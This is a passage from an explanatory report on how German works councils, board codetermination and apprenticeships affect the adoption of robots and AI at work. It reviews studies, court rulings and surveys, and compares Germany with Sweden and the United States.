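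Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people the plant does not hire. Workers over 55 who lose a job often struggle to find another, while younger workers usually succeed, so protecting the older group could prevent more harm than it causes. But the younger workers in the study already had at least two years at a plant. The study does not follow entrants with no experience, who might find it harder to recover from missing out on a first job.

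### How far councils caused the difference

Employees choose whether to elect a council, so plants with one may differ from those without in many other ways, most obviously size. In 2015, 89% of workers in plants with more than 500 employees had a council, compared with 9% in plants with 5 to 50. Matching workers by plant size reduces this problem, and the results were similar when Findeisen and colleagues allowed large and small plants to follow different trends.

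The pairs make workers comparable within each type of plant, but not between the two types. The triple difference gives the council's effect only if the other changes that accompany robots are similar in both types of plant. If plants with a council usually bought robots because orders were growing, while other plants bought them to cut costs, retention would be higher with a council even if the council did nothing. When Findeisen and colleagues accounted for investment in information technology and in buildings, which is a sign of expansion, the estimated effect on retention took longer to appear and became larger but less precise.

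The matching did not account for whether an industry or company collective agreement covered the plant, so the effects attributed to works councils may partly reflect strong unions.

The estimates for individual workers are also less precise than they look, because Findeisen and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if each pair of matched workers provided separate evidence. But companies install robots in whole plants, and the same events affect many workers in a plant. If a plant loses its biggest customer, for example, fifty people may leave for that reason.

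A standard formula shows how much this can matter when plants are the same size:

**Increase in variance = 1 + (workers per plant − 1) × correlation between coworkers' outcomes**

The sample has about 25 workers per plant. If the correlation among workers in the same plant were only 0.05, the variance would be 2.2 times as large, and margins of error would be about one and a half times as wide. The true correlation could be higher or lower. The study also reports 90% intervals instead of the more usual 95%, so some results that appear significant might not be significant under a stricter calculation.

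Three years is also a short time to follow workers. A council that delays a dismissal until a court case ends would raise retention at first, even if the worker eventually lost the job. Dauth and colleagues followed manufacturing workers for twenty years, but they did not compare plants with and without councils.

Better evidence of cause and effect comes from changes in who sits on a council. Budde, Dohmen and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Representatives*, studied the full-time representatives on German councils, some of whom previously held blue-collar jobs. Blue-collar workers worry more about losing their jobs, so representatives from blue-collar jobs might do more to prevent dismissals. Budde and colleagues compared plants where the blue-collar share of representatives rose sharply after an election with similar plants where it did not. They also used retirements, because their timing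 has little to do with a plant's current business and a retiring blue-collar representative is more likely than a retiring white-collar one to be replaced by someone from the other group.

With more blue-collar representatives, annual turnover fell by about 0.8 percentage points from a base of 11%. This was entirely because fewer people left for unemployment and fewer plants closed. Moves to other employers did not change, and wages hardly changed. Budde and colleagues did not study robots, but they compared only plants that already had councils, so their results do not depend on why some plants elect one. Their findings make the main result about robots more credible because they show that representatives can influence whether people lose their jobs.

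### Workers on company boards

German workers also have a say through seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors a company's top managers and helps decide on large investments. Companies with 500 to 2,000 employees must give workers a third of the seats, and larger ones must give them half. Even when the seats are split evenly, shareholders can outvote workers because the shareholders' side holds the tie-breaking vote, as Jäger and Schoefer explain in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026).

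According to the hold-up argument, giving workers this power should discourage investment. A change in German law made it possible to test this. Before August 1994, every new stock corporation had to give workers a third of its board seats, whatever its size. The reform ended the requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it permanently for existing ones.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compares corporations founded shortly before and after the reform. The two groups were similar except for their boards. To check that the founding year itself did not explain any difference, the paper makes the same comparison for limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

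Companies with worker directors used more capital, outsourced less and produced more per worker, the opposite of what the simple hold-up argument predicts. The published version of the study, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), concludes more cautiously that worker directors, if anything, increased capital. It found no effect on wages or on workers' share of income. Jäger and Schoefer can rule out a wage increase of more than about 4%, while estimates of the pay advantage for American union members are usually 10% to 20%.

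One explanation is that worker directors bargain over investment as well as pay. Workers have a reason to support new equipment if they expect it to make their jobs more secure. But more investment is not always better. Jäger and colleagues note that workers might encourage managers to build up the company at the owners' expense. The study measures capital in general, so it does not show whether the additional equipment included robots.

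Despite this result, the hold-up argument may still apply in other settings. Worker directors in these companies hold a minority of seats and do not set wages, so they may have had too little power to demand a share of the returns. Presidente's evidence that hold-up leads firms to buy robots concerned legal rights and employee representation across countries, which may give workers more bargaining power than a third of the seats on a board.

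Studies elsewhere have mostly found small effects too. In Finland, a 1991 law gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation, and Jäger and Schoefer report slightly higher wages and larger gains in productivity. In Norway, workers at companies with worker directors earn more, but Blandhol and coauthors attribute this to the companies being larger and more unionized. French worker directors have had limited access to the committees that prepare board decisions, and *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found no significant effect on company performance.

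In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the evidence on worker representation on boards and on works councils, and concluded that the effects on workers and firms are zero or slightly positive. They also examined major codetermination reforms in European countries since the 1960s and found no significant change in wages, productivity growth or workers' share of national income. These country-level estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

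Jäger and colleagues suggest that the effects are small partly because the laws give workers little authority, and partly because European managers often consult employees informally anyway. Unions and collective agreements may already solve some of the same problems. The robot study fits this account because councils made a clear difference mainly where workers were easy to replace and management had the least reason to keep them.

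## How worker representatives negotiate over AI

A German works council can often stop its company from putting AI software into use, though not from buying a robot. A 1972 clause in the Works Constitution Act requires the council's consent for technical devices that are, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English text, "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees." Office software usually records who used it, when and for what, whereas a welding robot need not record anything about the people around it.

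Courts read the clause more broadly than its wording suggests. Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* that the clause covers a device if it is objectively suitable for monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone.

### German rules on AI

A 2021 reform added rules that mention AI by name, including one that makes it easier for councils to bring in outside experts. A council normally has to show that it needs an expert before the company pays for one, but the law presumes this need when the council has to assess AI. The company cannot argue that its own IT staff know enough. The two sides still have to agree on the person, the amount of work and the cost, and if they can't, the council has to go to a labor court.

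The company must inform and consult the council about working procedures that use AI, as it must about planned equipment. Gehrmann and colleagues say it must explain how the tool works and what effects it will have. The company has to hand over existing documents but does not have to write new ones, which limits what a council can learn about an outside vendor's product.

Employers need the council's approval for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss, and the reform made clear that this also applies when AI helps draw up the guidelines. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers, gives the example of a tool that filters employees for redundancy. An assistant that only answers questions and drafts text would not normally fall under this rule.

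If a company ignores the consent rule, a labor court can suspend an AI system that is already running until the company has negotiated. Covington warns that a court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. A company that fails to inform the council usually faces only a court order to provide the information.

### An office assistant and a private chatbot

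Suppose an insurer with 400 employees wants to give them all an AI assistant, such as Microsoft Copilot, through company accounts. The assistant logs each request and can write meeting minutes. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, another law firm's guide, points out that such minutes would show who said what. The insurer therefore needs the council's consent, even if it promises never to look at the records. If the insurer and the council cannot agree, the conciliation committee decides.

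Councils often want deadlines for deleting personal data or rules on where the company stores it. In December 2024, the regional labor court of Hesse ruled that councils cannot use the monitoring clause to force a company to accept data protection rules. The insurer's council could insist that managers not rate employees from the assistant's logs, but it would need the company's agreement to set a storage location.

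A works council has much less power if employees use a chatbot through their own accounts. A medical technology manufacturer let staff use ChatGPT and similar tools voluntarily, through private accounts at their own expense, and published guidelines on its intranet. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the works council asked the Hamburg labor court to prohibit the tools and the guidelines.

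The court refused in January 2024. Bird & Bird reports that the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used the chatbot voluntarily and only through a browser, and the employer had no access to what they typed. LexBlog notes that the court also rejected the council's claims under the clauses on workplace conduct and health protection.

A court of first instance made this decision on an urgent application, so other courts may decide differently. Covington still advised employers in 2026 to agree with the council on clear rules for using AI tools, under the clause on conduct. The manufacturer's case would also have been weaker if it had provided the accounts itself and could see records of their use.

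The ruling still leaves much AI use outside the council's control, because German employers have not formally introduced most of the AI applications their employees use. A company can avoid negotiations by letting employees use AI through their private accounts, but then it cannot easily connect the chatbot to company files or control where confidential information goes. It may also miss some of the productivity gains that Arntz and colleagues linked to formally introducing AI.

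### What AI agreements contain

Councils and companies usually settle these matters in a works agreement, a written contract that applies directly to the employees. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026) advises personnel managers to write rules for categories of use, such as decision support or profiling, rather than for named products that companies will replace within 18 months. The table shows common subjects of AI agreements and whether the law lets a council insist on them.

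| Subject | Possible terms | Can the council insist? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Which tasks AI may do, and which decisions a person must review, such as rejecting a job applicant | Partly, if the use involves monitoring, conduct or selection guidelines |
| Performance data | Who may see the records, and a ban on using them to rate individuals | Yes |
| Training | Courses before or during the introduction of AI | Yes, if AI changes jobs so much that existing skills no longer suffice |
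| Jobs | A promise not to dismiss people because of AI | No |
| Review | Fixed review dates, and new negotiations after major updates | Only for rules on which it can insist |

Either side can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice. Rules that the conciliation committee could have imposed, such as limits on performance data, then usually stay in force until the two sides agree on new ones. Voluntary promises, such as job guarantees, generally lapse unless the agreement extends them.

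As with robots, a council can still offer its consent in exchange for a job guarantee. But the company can refuse and take the dispute over monitoring to the conciliation committee, which can approve the software without any promise about jobs. The council's leverage over jobs therefore comes largely from how much the delay would cost the company.

According to ad-hocnews, the truck maker MAN has a group-wide agreement under which AI should relieve employees, not make them redundant. The Bavarian branch of the trade union federation DGB gave MAN's works council an award for the agreement in June 2026. A principle like this gives less protection than a ban on dismissals until a fixed date, because the two sides can disagree about whether AI was the reason a job disappeared.

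Some employers test AI before they settle the rules. The metalworkers' union IG Metall, which has about 2,500 employees of its own, let staff try AI under protected conditions and then used the results to draw up binding agreements. Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern* reports that these rules are meant to encourage the use of AI in general but rule it out in some cases.

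### A survey of companies with works councils

The best figures on how these rights work in practice come from *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, a study by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) for the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. They surveyed managers at German companies with a works council and at least 50 employees, covering 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. They also interviewed works council members at more than 220 of these companies each year. The sample favored large companies and industries where AI is especially useful, so it does not represent the whole economy.

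| Reported by works councils | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Enough opportunities for training on AI | 42% | 57% |
| Dispute with management over what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
| Use of the right to an outside expert | 16% | 17% |
| No steps taken to build expertise on AI | 70% | 51% |
| A specific agreement on AI | 4 companies | 31 companies |

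Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, the number with an AI agreement rose from 2 to 12, so the overall rise is not just a result of surveying different companies. But only 31 of the works councils interviewed in 2025, about 13%, had an AI agreement. Other councils may regulate AI through general agreements on IT systems, which also became more common.

Councils have most influence when they take part before the company has chosen a system. Only 35% of councils were involved in planning new technology, compared with 53% in introducing it and 44% in monitoring its use. These figures cover all new technology, not only AI, and hardly changed between the two years. The law requires consultation during planning, so many companies either ignore this duty or consult in a way that councils do not regard as involvement.

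Krzywdzinski and Wotschack report that management regularly involves the works council in about half of the companies they studied. In the other half, councils have to fight even for their legal rights, and they argue with management over how long pilot projects should last, whether to bring in experts and how to handle data. Both kinds of company exist in every industry studied, although cooperation is somewhat more common in larger firms.

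Lack of knowledge is another obstacle. Brenscheidt notes that employers can see vendors' documents and internal assessments, while councils depend on what employers choose to disclose. Sometimes even the employer does not know how a vendor's system reaches its results. The right to an expert should help, but few councils use it. Councils also reported worse access to outside advice on AI in 2025 than in 2024.

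Disputes over the definition of AI may be one reason, because if a system does not count as AI, the council has to show that it needs an expert. vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model agreement from an employers' association, adopts the definition in the EU's AI Act. It covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This broad definition would settle many disputes in the council's favor.

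*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026), an article in *Work and Occupations*, compares how works councils at three German information and communications technology companies tried to influence the adoption and use of AI tools. Its aim is to identify the conditions that allow workers to gain a say in these decisions.

### Effects on jobs and workload

Among the companies in the Weizenbaum survey that reported productivity gains from AI, 82% used them to improve products and reduce errors, 70% to cut overtime, 47% to make work less intense and 40% to reduce staff. That 40% is a large share for companies with works councils, though Krzywdzinski and Wotschack stress that it is a minority. About a third of managers and council members thought AI slightly reduced the number of jobs, and most of the rest saw no effect.

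*Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong, 2026) reports more favorable results from a separate survey of works councils. Many councils reported a lower workload after their companies introduced AI, and the number of jobs had risen slightly after two years. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2026), a foundation linked to the unions, sees this as a sign that codetermination has a positive influence.

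Neither survey can show this, because both cover only workplaces with a council. Growing companies may be more likely to invest in AI and would have added jobs anyway. Findeisen and colleagues compared workplaces with and without a council in their study of robots, but no study has done this for AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, which describes a project on German works councils, calls the subject largely unstudied.

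Among companies with a council, reports that AI had made work more intense were significantly less common where management involved the council from the start, according to heise's *AI Turbo in Operation*, an article on the Weizenbaum survey. Early involvement may lead to better systems. But the survey interviewed managers and council members, not ordinary employees, and a council on good terms with management may also view AI more favorably.

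### The cost of delay

In September 2026, the German employers' federation BDA complained that codetermination was dangerously slowing the introduction of new work tools, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* reports. It wants deadlines for negotiations and wants employers to be able to act in urgent cases, at least provisionally, without waiting for the works council or a conciliation committee. The union IG Metall replied that works councils protect employees' health and rights and should have more power, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026).

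Delay matters more for AI than for robots because AI tools become outdated sooner. Suppose negotiations delay a new technology by six months but make employees more willing to use it. The table shows how much more benefit the technology would have to bring each month to make up for the delay.

| Time until replacement | Time in use after the delay | Increase in monthly benefit needed |
|---|---|---|
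| 12 years (a robot) | 11.5 years | 4% |
| 3 years | 2.5 years | 20% |
| 18 months | 12 months | 50% |

A company could therefore lose a third of the total benefit from a short-lived AI tool because of a delay that would hardly matter for a robot. It would lose much less if one agreement also covered the tools that follow. Brenscheidt recommends such agreements for this reason, with new negotiations only after major changes to a system. Otherwise, every newly trained version of a model could lead to another round of negotiations.

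The evidence that negotiation causes long delays comes mainly from employers and their advisers. The law firm Covington says that conciliation proceedings often delay AI projects substantially, but lawyers are most likely to see the difficult cases. Martin Krzywdzinski agrees that consultation can slow the introduction of new systems, but tells heise that the time is worthwhile.

Works councils have not prevented companies from adopting AI quickly. In the Weizenbaum survey, the share of companies that regularly used at least one AI application rose from 50% to 62% in one year. Part of this increase may come from changes in the sample. Among companies surveyed twice, use in research and development rose from 30% to 41%, but use in administration rose only from 37% to 38%. These figures also cannot show whether the same companies would have adopted AI faster without a council.

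A better test would compare similar companies with and without a council and measure how long each takes to go from choosing an AI system to using it. It would also have to count how many employees used the system afterward. Council members and managers both reported that employees' acceptance of AI had grown by 2025, and acceptance was higher where councils took part. If negotiation increases acceptance, a system introduced later could still end up with more users.

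The German government wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI, but does not want to abolish codetermination. It has asked unions and employers' associations for proposals. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the two sides agreed on a joint position about AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of codetermination. The BDA's proposal would keep the works council's right to consent but let a company start using a system at once, which would give the company less reason to offer a job guarantee in return for consent.

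### Who has a works council

Most private-sector workers in Germany have no works council to negotiate for them. In *The Demise of Works Councils in Germany*, Kohaut and Schnabel (2024) used a representative survey of plants with at least five employees and found that the share of private-sector workers in a plant with a council fell from almost 45% in 2007 to 38.7% in 2022.

| Private-sector plants with a works council | 2007 | 2022 |
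|---|---|---|
| All plants with at least five employees | 10.1% | 7.8% |
| 51 to 200 employees | 46% | 34% |
| More than 200 employees | 81% | 74% |
| Plants up to five years old | 6.6% | 2.5% |

Councils have declined partly because new plants rarely elect one and some plants that had one have closed. On average, about 7% of councils in plants that stay open also disappear each year, although employees elsewhere elect new ones. Kohaut and Schnabel found that councils were less common in plants without a collective agreement, in plants run by their owners and in plants with some other form of employee representation. Managers often set up these alternatives, such as round tables, which lack a council's legal powers.

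These figures suggest a sharp divide in who has a council among workers in AI-exposed occupations, though they do not show how many do. Generative AI is most common in large and young workplaces and in industries such as information technology and finance, according to the Federal Employment Agency's research institute (IAB 2026). An office worker at a large insurer is therefore likely to have a council, while a programmer at a new software company almost certainly does not.

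Public employees have much higher coverage, at 87% in 2022. But most government offices have staff councils, which operate under separate laws. The federal staff council law does not include the AI rules of the 2021 reform. Zöllner (2024) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that some observers want to change this.

Industry-wide rules could also cover workers who have no works council. Klengel (2026), a labor lawyer at the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that councils are doing their best but that Germany will need standards set above the company level.

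### Sweden and the United States

In Sweden, unions negotiate directly with employers over technology. Under the codetermination law of 1976, an employer with a collective agreement must open negotiations with the union before deciding on an important change to its operations. Reorganizing a claims department around an AI system would probably qualify, but buying a few chatbot subscriptions might not. If local talks fail, the union can request national talks. The employer normally has to wait until these are over, but it can then decide without the union's agreement.

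A Swedish union therefore cannot block software as a German works council can, and no committee can impose a compromise on the employer. But collective agreements cover about nine in ten Swedish employees, including most office workers, so the duty to negotiate covers a far larger share of workers than German works councils do. The law also lets employers act before negotiating for urgent reasons, much as the BDA proposes for Germany. A larger share of firms use AI in Sweden than in Germany, so a broad duty to negotiate is compatible with fast adoption, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

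American employers have to negotiate only if their workers have a recognized union. They must then bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. These usually include the effects of new technology on jobs, but not always the decision to buy it. TechEquity's *Take the mic* (2025) calls unions the most effective way for workers to influence technology, but notes that only a minority of American workers belong to one.

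Where American unions are strong, they have won more specific limits on AI than most German councils could demand. Film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Without restrictions, a studio could have generated a first draft with AI and hired a writer to revise it for a lower fee. Under the resulting Writers Guild agreement, text produced by AI does not count as a writer's work or as source material, so it cannot reduce the writer's pay or credit in this way. Studios cannot require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The agreement did not settle whether studios could train AI on existing scripts.

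After a three-day strike in October 2024, the union for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts and the port employers agreed to a six-year contract that rules out fully automated equipment. Employers can install partly automated cranes, but they have to add workers if they do. These terms protect jobs directly, but they also make automation less profitable and could keep the cost of moving goods higher than necessary.

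Both unions negotiated with an association of employers, and both could stop production across much of an industry. Their agreements are therefore closer to sectoral bargaining than to the usual American pattern, in which unions negotiate with each firm separately. Few American office workers have this power. Partnership on AI's *Seeking Worker Input in the Use of AI* describes smaller agreements, in which three unions secured AI-related job protections for about 30,000 workers in the United States, Italy and Ireland.

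American unions and German works councils also have leverage at different times. An American union is usually strongest when its contract expires, since most contracts prohibit strikes until then. The dockworkers' contract runs until 2030, and new technology may cause problems before then that the negotiators did not foresee. A German works council cannot call a strike, but it can withhold its consent whenever the company wants to introduce a system that could monitor employees.

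## How apprenticeship affects technology choice and young workers' careers

Works councils mainly protect a plant's current employees, while new workers depend more on whether firms are willing to train them. In Germany, Austria and Switzerland, that training is usually an apprenticeship. Apprenticeships may affect which technologies firms adopt, because they give firms a supply of inexpensive beginners and tie workers' skills to one occupation.

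### Why firms pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere

An apprentice who qualifies as an office clerk can use most of the training at another company. In the standard theory, which the economist Gary Becker developed in the 1960s, firms never pay for general skills like these. Other employers would pay the trained worker the full value of the skills, so the firm would have to match that wage and could not recover its costs. Workers would have to pay for the training themselves, for example by accepting very low wages while they learn.

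German firms do pay for apprentices' training, however. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, cite a conservative estimate that an apprentice cost a large German firm more than DM 7,500 (about €3,800) a year, after subtracting the value of the apprentice's work. They argue that firms pay because wages are compressed. If training raises a worker's output by more than it raises the worker's pay, the firm keeps the difference.

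Suppose an untrained worker produces €40,000 a year and earns €36,000. Training raises output to €52,000.

| | Pay rises as much as output | Compressed wages |
|---|---|---|
| Wage after training | €48,000 | €42,000 |
| Firm's yearly profit without training | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Firm's yearly profit with training | €4,000 | €10,000 |
| Firm's yearly gain from training | €0 | €6,000 |

In the first case, the firm earns €4,000 a year from the worker, perhaps because changing jobs is difficult and the worker accepts slightly lower pay to stay. But it would earn the same from an untrained worker, so it has no reason to pay for training. It would have a reason only if the gap between output and pay were larger for skilled workers than for unskilled ones.

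The firm's total gain also depends on how many apprentices stay:

**Gain per apprentice = share who stay × years they stay × (rise in output − rise in wage) − cost of training**

If training costs the firm €15,000 per apprentice and those who stay remain for five years, the firm breaks even when half of its apprentices stay. At German firms, 75% of apprentices who finished in 2025 stayed on, down from a record 79% in 2024, according to IAB (2026). At 75%, the firm in the example gains €7,500 per apprentice.

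Unions and minimum wages can compress pay, but Acemoglu and Pischke show that other things can too, such as difficulty finding a new job or proving one's skills to a new employer. This helps explain why even American firms pay for some general training. Temporary employment agencies, for instance, teach new staff typing and computer skills at their own expense.

If the argument is right, firms should train more where wages are more compressed. The table compares four countries for which Acemoglu and Pischke give figures on both training and wages. The wage ratio is the mid-1980s pay of a worker near the top of the pay scale (the 90th percentile) divided by that of a worker near the bottom (the 10th).

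| Country | Wage ratio | Young or newly hired workers who received formal training |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.3 | 72% |
| Japan | 2.7 | 67% |
| France | 3.4 | 24% |
| United States | 5.6 | 10% |

The ranking matches the theory's prediction, but four countries are too few to test it, and the training figures come from surveys with different methods. In another American survey, the share was 17%.

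Compressed wages give firms a reason to offer training, but young people also need a reason to train for a certificate in a single occupation. Estevez-Abe, Iversen and Soskice argued in 2001 that people invest in specific skills if they have some protection against losing the return. Job security provides that protection for firm-specific skills, as in Hall and Soskice's account. Good unemployment benefits can provide it for skills used throughout an industry, because a machinist who loses a job can wait for another machinist's job instead of taking the first job available. Denmark can therefore use such benefits to support apprenticeships despite its light dismissal rules.

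### Apprentices and the spread of computers

Specific skills could also make firms slower to adopt new technology. Rendall and Weiss (2016), in *Employment polarization and the role of the apprenticeship system*, assume that workers who completed an apprenticeship are better at routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, than other workers without a degree. A firm that replaces former apprentices with computers loses this extra productivity, and their training becomes obsolete. It therefore gains less from the computers than a firm that replaces untrained staff.

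The test covered 182 West German regions. Until the mid-1970s, each state decided how to support apprenticeships, so the number of new contracts varied widely across regions. Regions with more new apprenticeship contracts per worker in 1978 and 1979 had fewer computers per worker in 1999 (a correlation of −0.45). These regions also lost fewer routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale.

The measure of computer use is a serious weakness. Rendall and Weiss had no regional data on computers, so they took the national share of people using one in each occupation and applied it to each region's mix of occupations. This treats a bank clerk as equally likely to use a computer in every region. The correlation therefore shows that regions with many apprentices had fewer people in occupations where computer use was common, but not whether firms there were slower to give computers to workers in the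 same occupation.

A second test gives only weak support to the idea that firms mainly replaced untrained workers. If they did, routine work should have led to a larger increase in computer use in occupations with few former apprentices than in those with many. In occupations with few, 10 percentage points more routine employment in 1979 was associated with 1.5 points more computer use in 1999. The estimate for occupations with many was only 0.2 points, but its margin of error was about 5 points either way, so the true effects could be the same.

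Former apprentices seem to have kept their routine jobs longer, so fewer computers did not necessarily mean worse careers. But skills specific to one occupation are a risk for anyone who has to leave it. About 40% of men who completed an apprenticeship between 1955 and 1970 later moved to a different broad sector, and about half of those said their occupational skills had become obsolete.

### Investment when trainees are scarce

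New trainees may have the opposite effect from workers who trained years ago, because they can learn whatever the new equipment requires. Lipowski (2024) tested this in *No Teens, No Tech*, using a school reform in eastern Germany. Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania added a thirteenth year to the school track that leads to university, so almost nobody graduated from it in 2001. About a third of the track's graduates normally start an apprenticeship, often in offices, media, retail or finance.

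Lipowski compared firms in the two states with similar firms in the rest of eastern Germany, looking only at those that had previously trained such graduates. From 2002 to 2004, firms in the two states had about 1.1 fewer of these trainees than they otherwise would have had, a drop of one-fifth. Their investment per worker was about €6,200 lower in 2002 and €5,300 lower in 2003. Before the reform, these firms had invested about €20,800 per worker a year.

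Investment then returned to normal, but firms did not make up the shortfall. Their machinery became more dated than that of firms in the other states. They also did not replace the missing trainees with less educated ones or with fully trained workers.

Trainees are hard to replace because firms lose more output when experienced workers take time to learn. When an experienced clerk spends a month learning new software, the firm loses a month of skilled work. A trainee produces little at first, so the firm loses much less, and the trainee has more years ahead to use the new skills. In line with this, investment fell most at firms whose existing staff had outdated skills.

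The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. At the study's average firm, which has 354 workers, €6,200 per worker comes to about €2.2 million. One missing trainee is unlikely to cause a loss that large at most firms. Other events in the two states could have contributed, although Lipowski found no comparable drop at firms that had not trained such graduates.

Two effects could reconcile these results with those of Rendall and Weiss. A firm may hesitate to adopt technology that replaces its workers' existing skills, but find it easier to buy equipment that needs new skills when it can train beginners to use it. A large apprenticeship system would then slow the adoption of some technologies and speed up the adoption of others.

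Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries installed more robots as their populations aged and middle-aged factory workers became scarce. A shortage of young trainees, however, seems to reduce investment, at least where new equipment requires new skills. An aging country could therefore install robots quickly but adopt office technology slowly.

### New techniques in the training curriculum

The content of training matters, as well as the number of apprentices. Switzerland has a binding national curriculum for each of about 220 occupations. Firms, industry associations, unions and public authorities update these curricula together, and technically advanced firms contribute much of the new material. A small workshop then has to teach its apprentices techniques it may never have used. Apprentices can use the necessary machines in courses shared between firms.

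Schultheiss and Backes-Gellner (2022), in *Does Updating Education Curricula Accelerate Technology Adoption in the Workplace?*, studied computer-controlled machine tools, computer-aided design and desktop publishing. They measured each technology's use by how often job advertisements mentioned it. They compared occupations before and after a curriculum update with occupations whose curricula had not yet been updated, and used international patents to account for how quickly each technology was developing anyway.

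Before a curriculum update, about 12% of job advertisements in the affected occupations mentioned the technology. In the four years after the new curriculum began, the share was about 10 percentage points higher than expected. After the first apprentices graduated, the difference grew to as much as 18 points. On average, the update doubled the initial share, which Schultheiss and Backes-Gellner equate to adopting the technology about four years earlier. The advantage faded after roughly ten years, when other firms had caught up.

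Firms' use of the new technology rose before anyone had graduated from the updated training, so a larger supply of skilled workers cannot explain the whole effect. Instructors had to learn the new techniques before teaching them, and the update also signaled to firms that their industry was about to change. Small firms without patents had lagged in the 1980s and early 1990s, but their use of the technology accelerated in the years when most of the updates took place.

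The results assume that the timing of curriculum updates is unrelated to demand for the technology. Schultheiss and Backes-Gellner argue that the regular review cycle and administrative delays largely determine the timing, and they found no unusual rise in the technology's use before an update. But industry associations help write the updates and may press for an update when they expect a technology to spread. Employers may also have begun mentioning a technique in job advertisements because the curriculum now named it.

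AI is harder for this system to handle because it changes quickly. Swiss authorities review each curriculum about every five years, and the first apprentices under a new one graduate up to four years later. A curriculum that named particular AI tools would be out of date long before then. General skills, such as checking an AI system's output, would stay useful longer.

Firms don't have to wait for a new curriculum to bring AI into training, however. In Germany, three in four instructors already teach about AI or use it to teach, according to *KI in der Ausbildung bereits häufig im Einsatz* (Risius and Hornickel, 2026). A smaller share of the companies surveyed, about half, used AI.

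### Robots and the choice between apprenticeship and university

Technology can also change how many young people become apprentices. Dauth and colleagues found a small shift from apprenticeships toward university in German regions exposed to robots. For each additional robot per thousand workers, the share of workers aged 30 or under with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09 points. At the average exposure of 4.6 robots per thousand workers, the university share rose by 0.5 points and the apprenticeship share fell by 0.4 points over twenty years.

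Both estimates are barely statistically significant, but they are consistent with the decline in factory hiring in the same regions. Young people also moved toward jobs with more analysis and problem-solving and fewer routine tasks.

The shift has at least two possible explanations. Factories may have offered fewer apprenticeships, so some school leavers went to university as a second choice. Or young people may have seen better prospects for graduates and chosen university even though apprenticeships were available. Young people would be worse off in the first case and better off in the second. The figures cover young workers in each region, so graduates who moved in from elsewhere could also account for part of the change.

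### AI and new apprenticeships

For AI, the best evidence comes from a German panel survey of about 3,000 workplaces a year. *Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training* (Muehlemann, 2025) uses it to study firms that adopted AI between 2019 and 2023. Over that period, the share using AI rose from 10% to 24% among firms with more than 250 employees and from 4% to 6% among smaller firms.

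The method is called staggered difference-in-differences because firms adopted AI in different years. For firms that adopted AI in 2021, for example, the method measures the change in their number of new apprentices and subtracts the change at firms that never used AI. It repeats this for firms that adopted AI in each of the other years and averages the results. A simpler regression would also compare late adopters with early ones, whose training might still be changing because of AI.

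Among firms that train apprentices, adopting AI was associated with 14% more new apprentices, with a margin of error from about 5% to 24%. A firm that usually hires seven apprentices a year would hire eight. The increase appeared in the year of adoption and was no longer statistically significant three years later. AI had no significant effect on whether firms trained apprentices at all, or on overall hiring and departures.

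The result does not quite establish that AI increased the total number of apprentices. If one in eight training firms stopped, that would offset a 14% rise at the firms that continued. About three in ten firms in the sample trained apprentices, so the share that train would have to fall by almost 4 percentage points. The estimated change was a fall of 1 point, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so a fall of almost 4 points is unlikely but possible.

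Muehlemann does not interpret the results as strictly causal. A new chief executive might both invest in AI and expand training. AI adopters were also growing faster, with 59% reporting rising sales in 2023, compared with 36% of other firms. The main estimate leaves out firms that later gave up AI, which nearly 10% of large firms did in 2023 alone. A simpler method that included them found an increase of about 7%.

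The effect on existing staff is less clear. Muehlemann found that AI adopters became about 4 percentage points more likely to provide continuing training (courses for current employees). After two to three years, more of this training went to people in highly skilled jobs. But an earlier version of the study, *AI Adoption and Workplace Training* (Muehlemann 2024), which covered only 2019 to 2021, found that firms provided less continuing training after adopting AI. Both versions found that adopters took on more new apprentices, so that result seems more reliable.

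Labor institutions may influence whether firms train workers more or less when they adopt new technology. Muehlemann cites research by Brunello and colleagues, which found that advanced digital technologies increased training in countries with strong employment protection and reduced it in countries with weak protection. This fits the argument that job security encourages investment in skills. But the research grouped AI with 3D printers, robots and other technologies, so it does not show how AI alone affects training.

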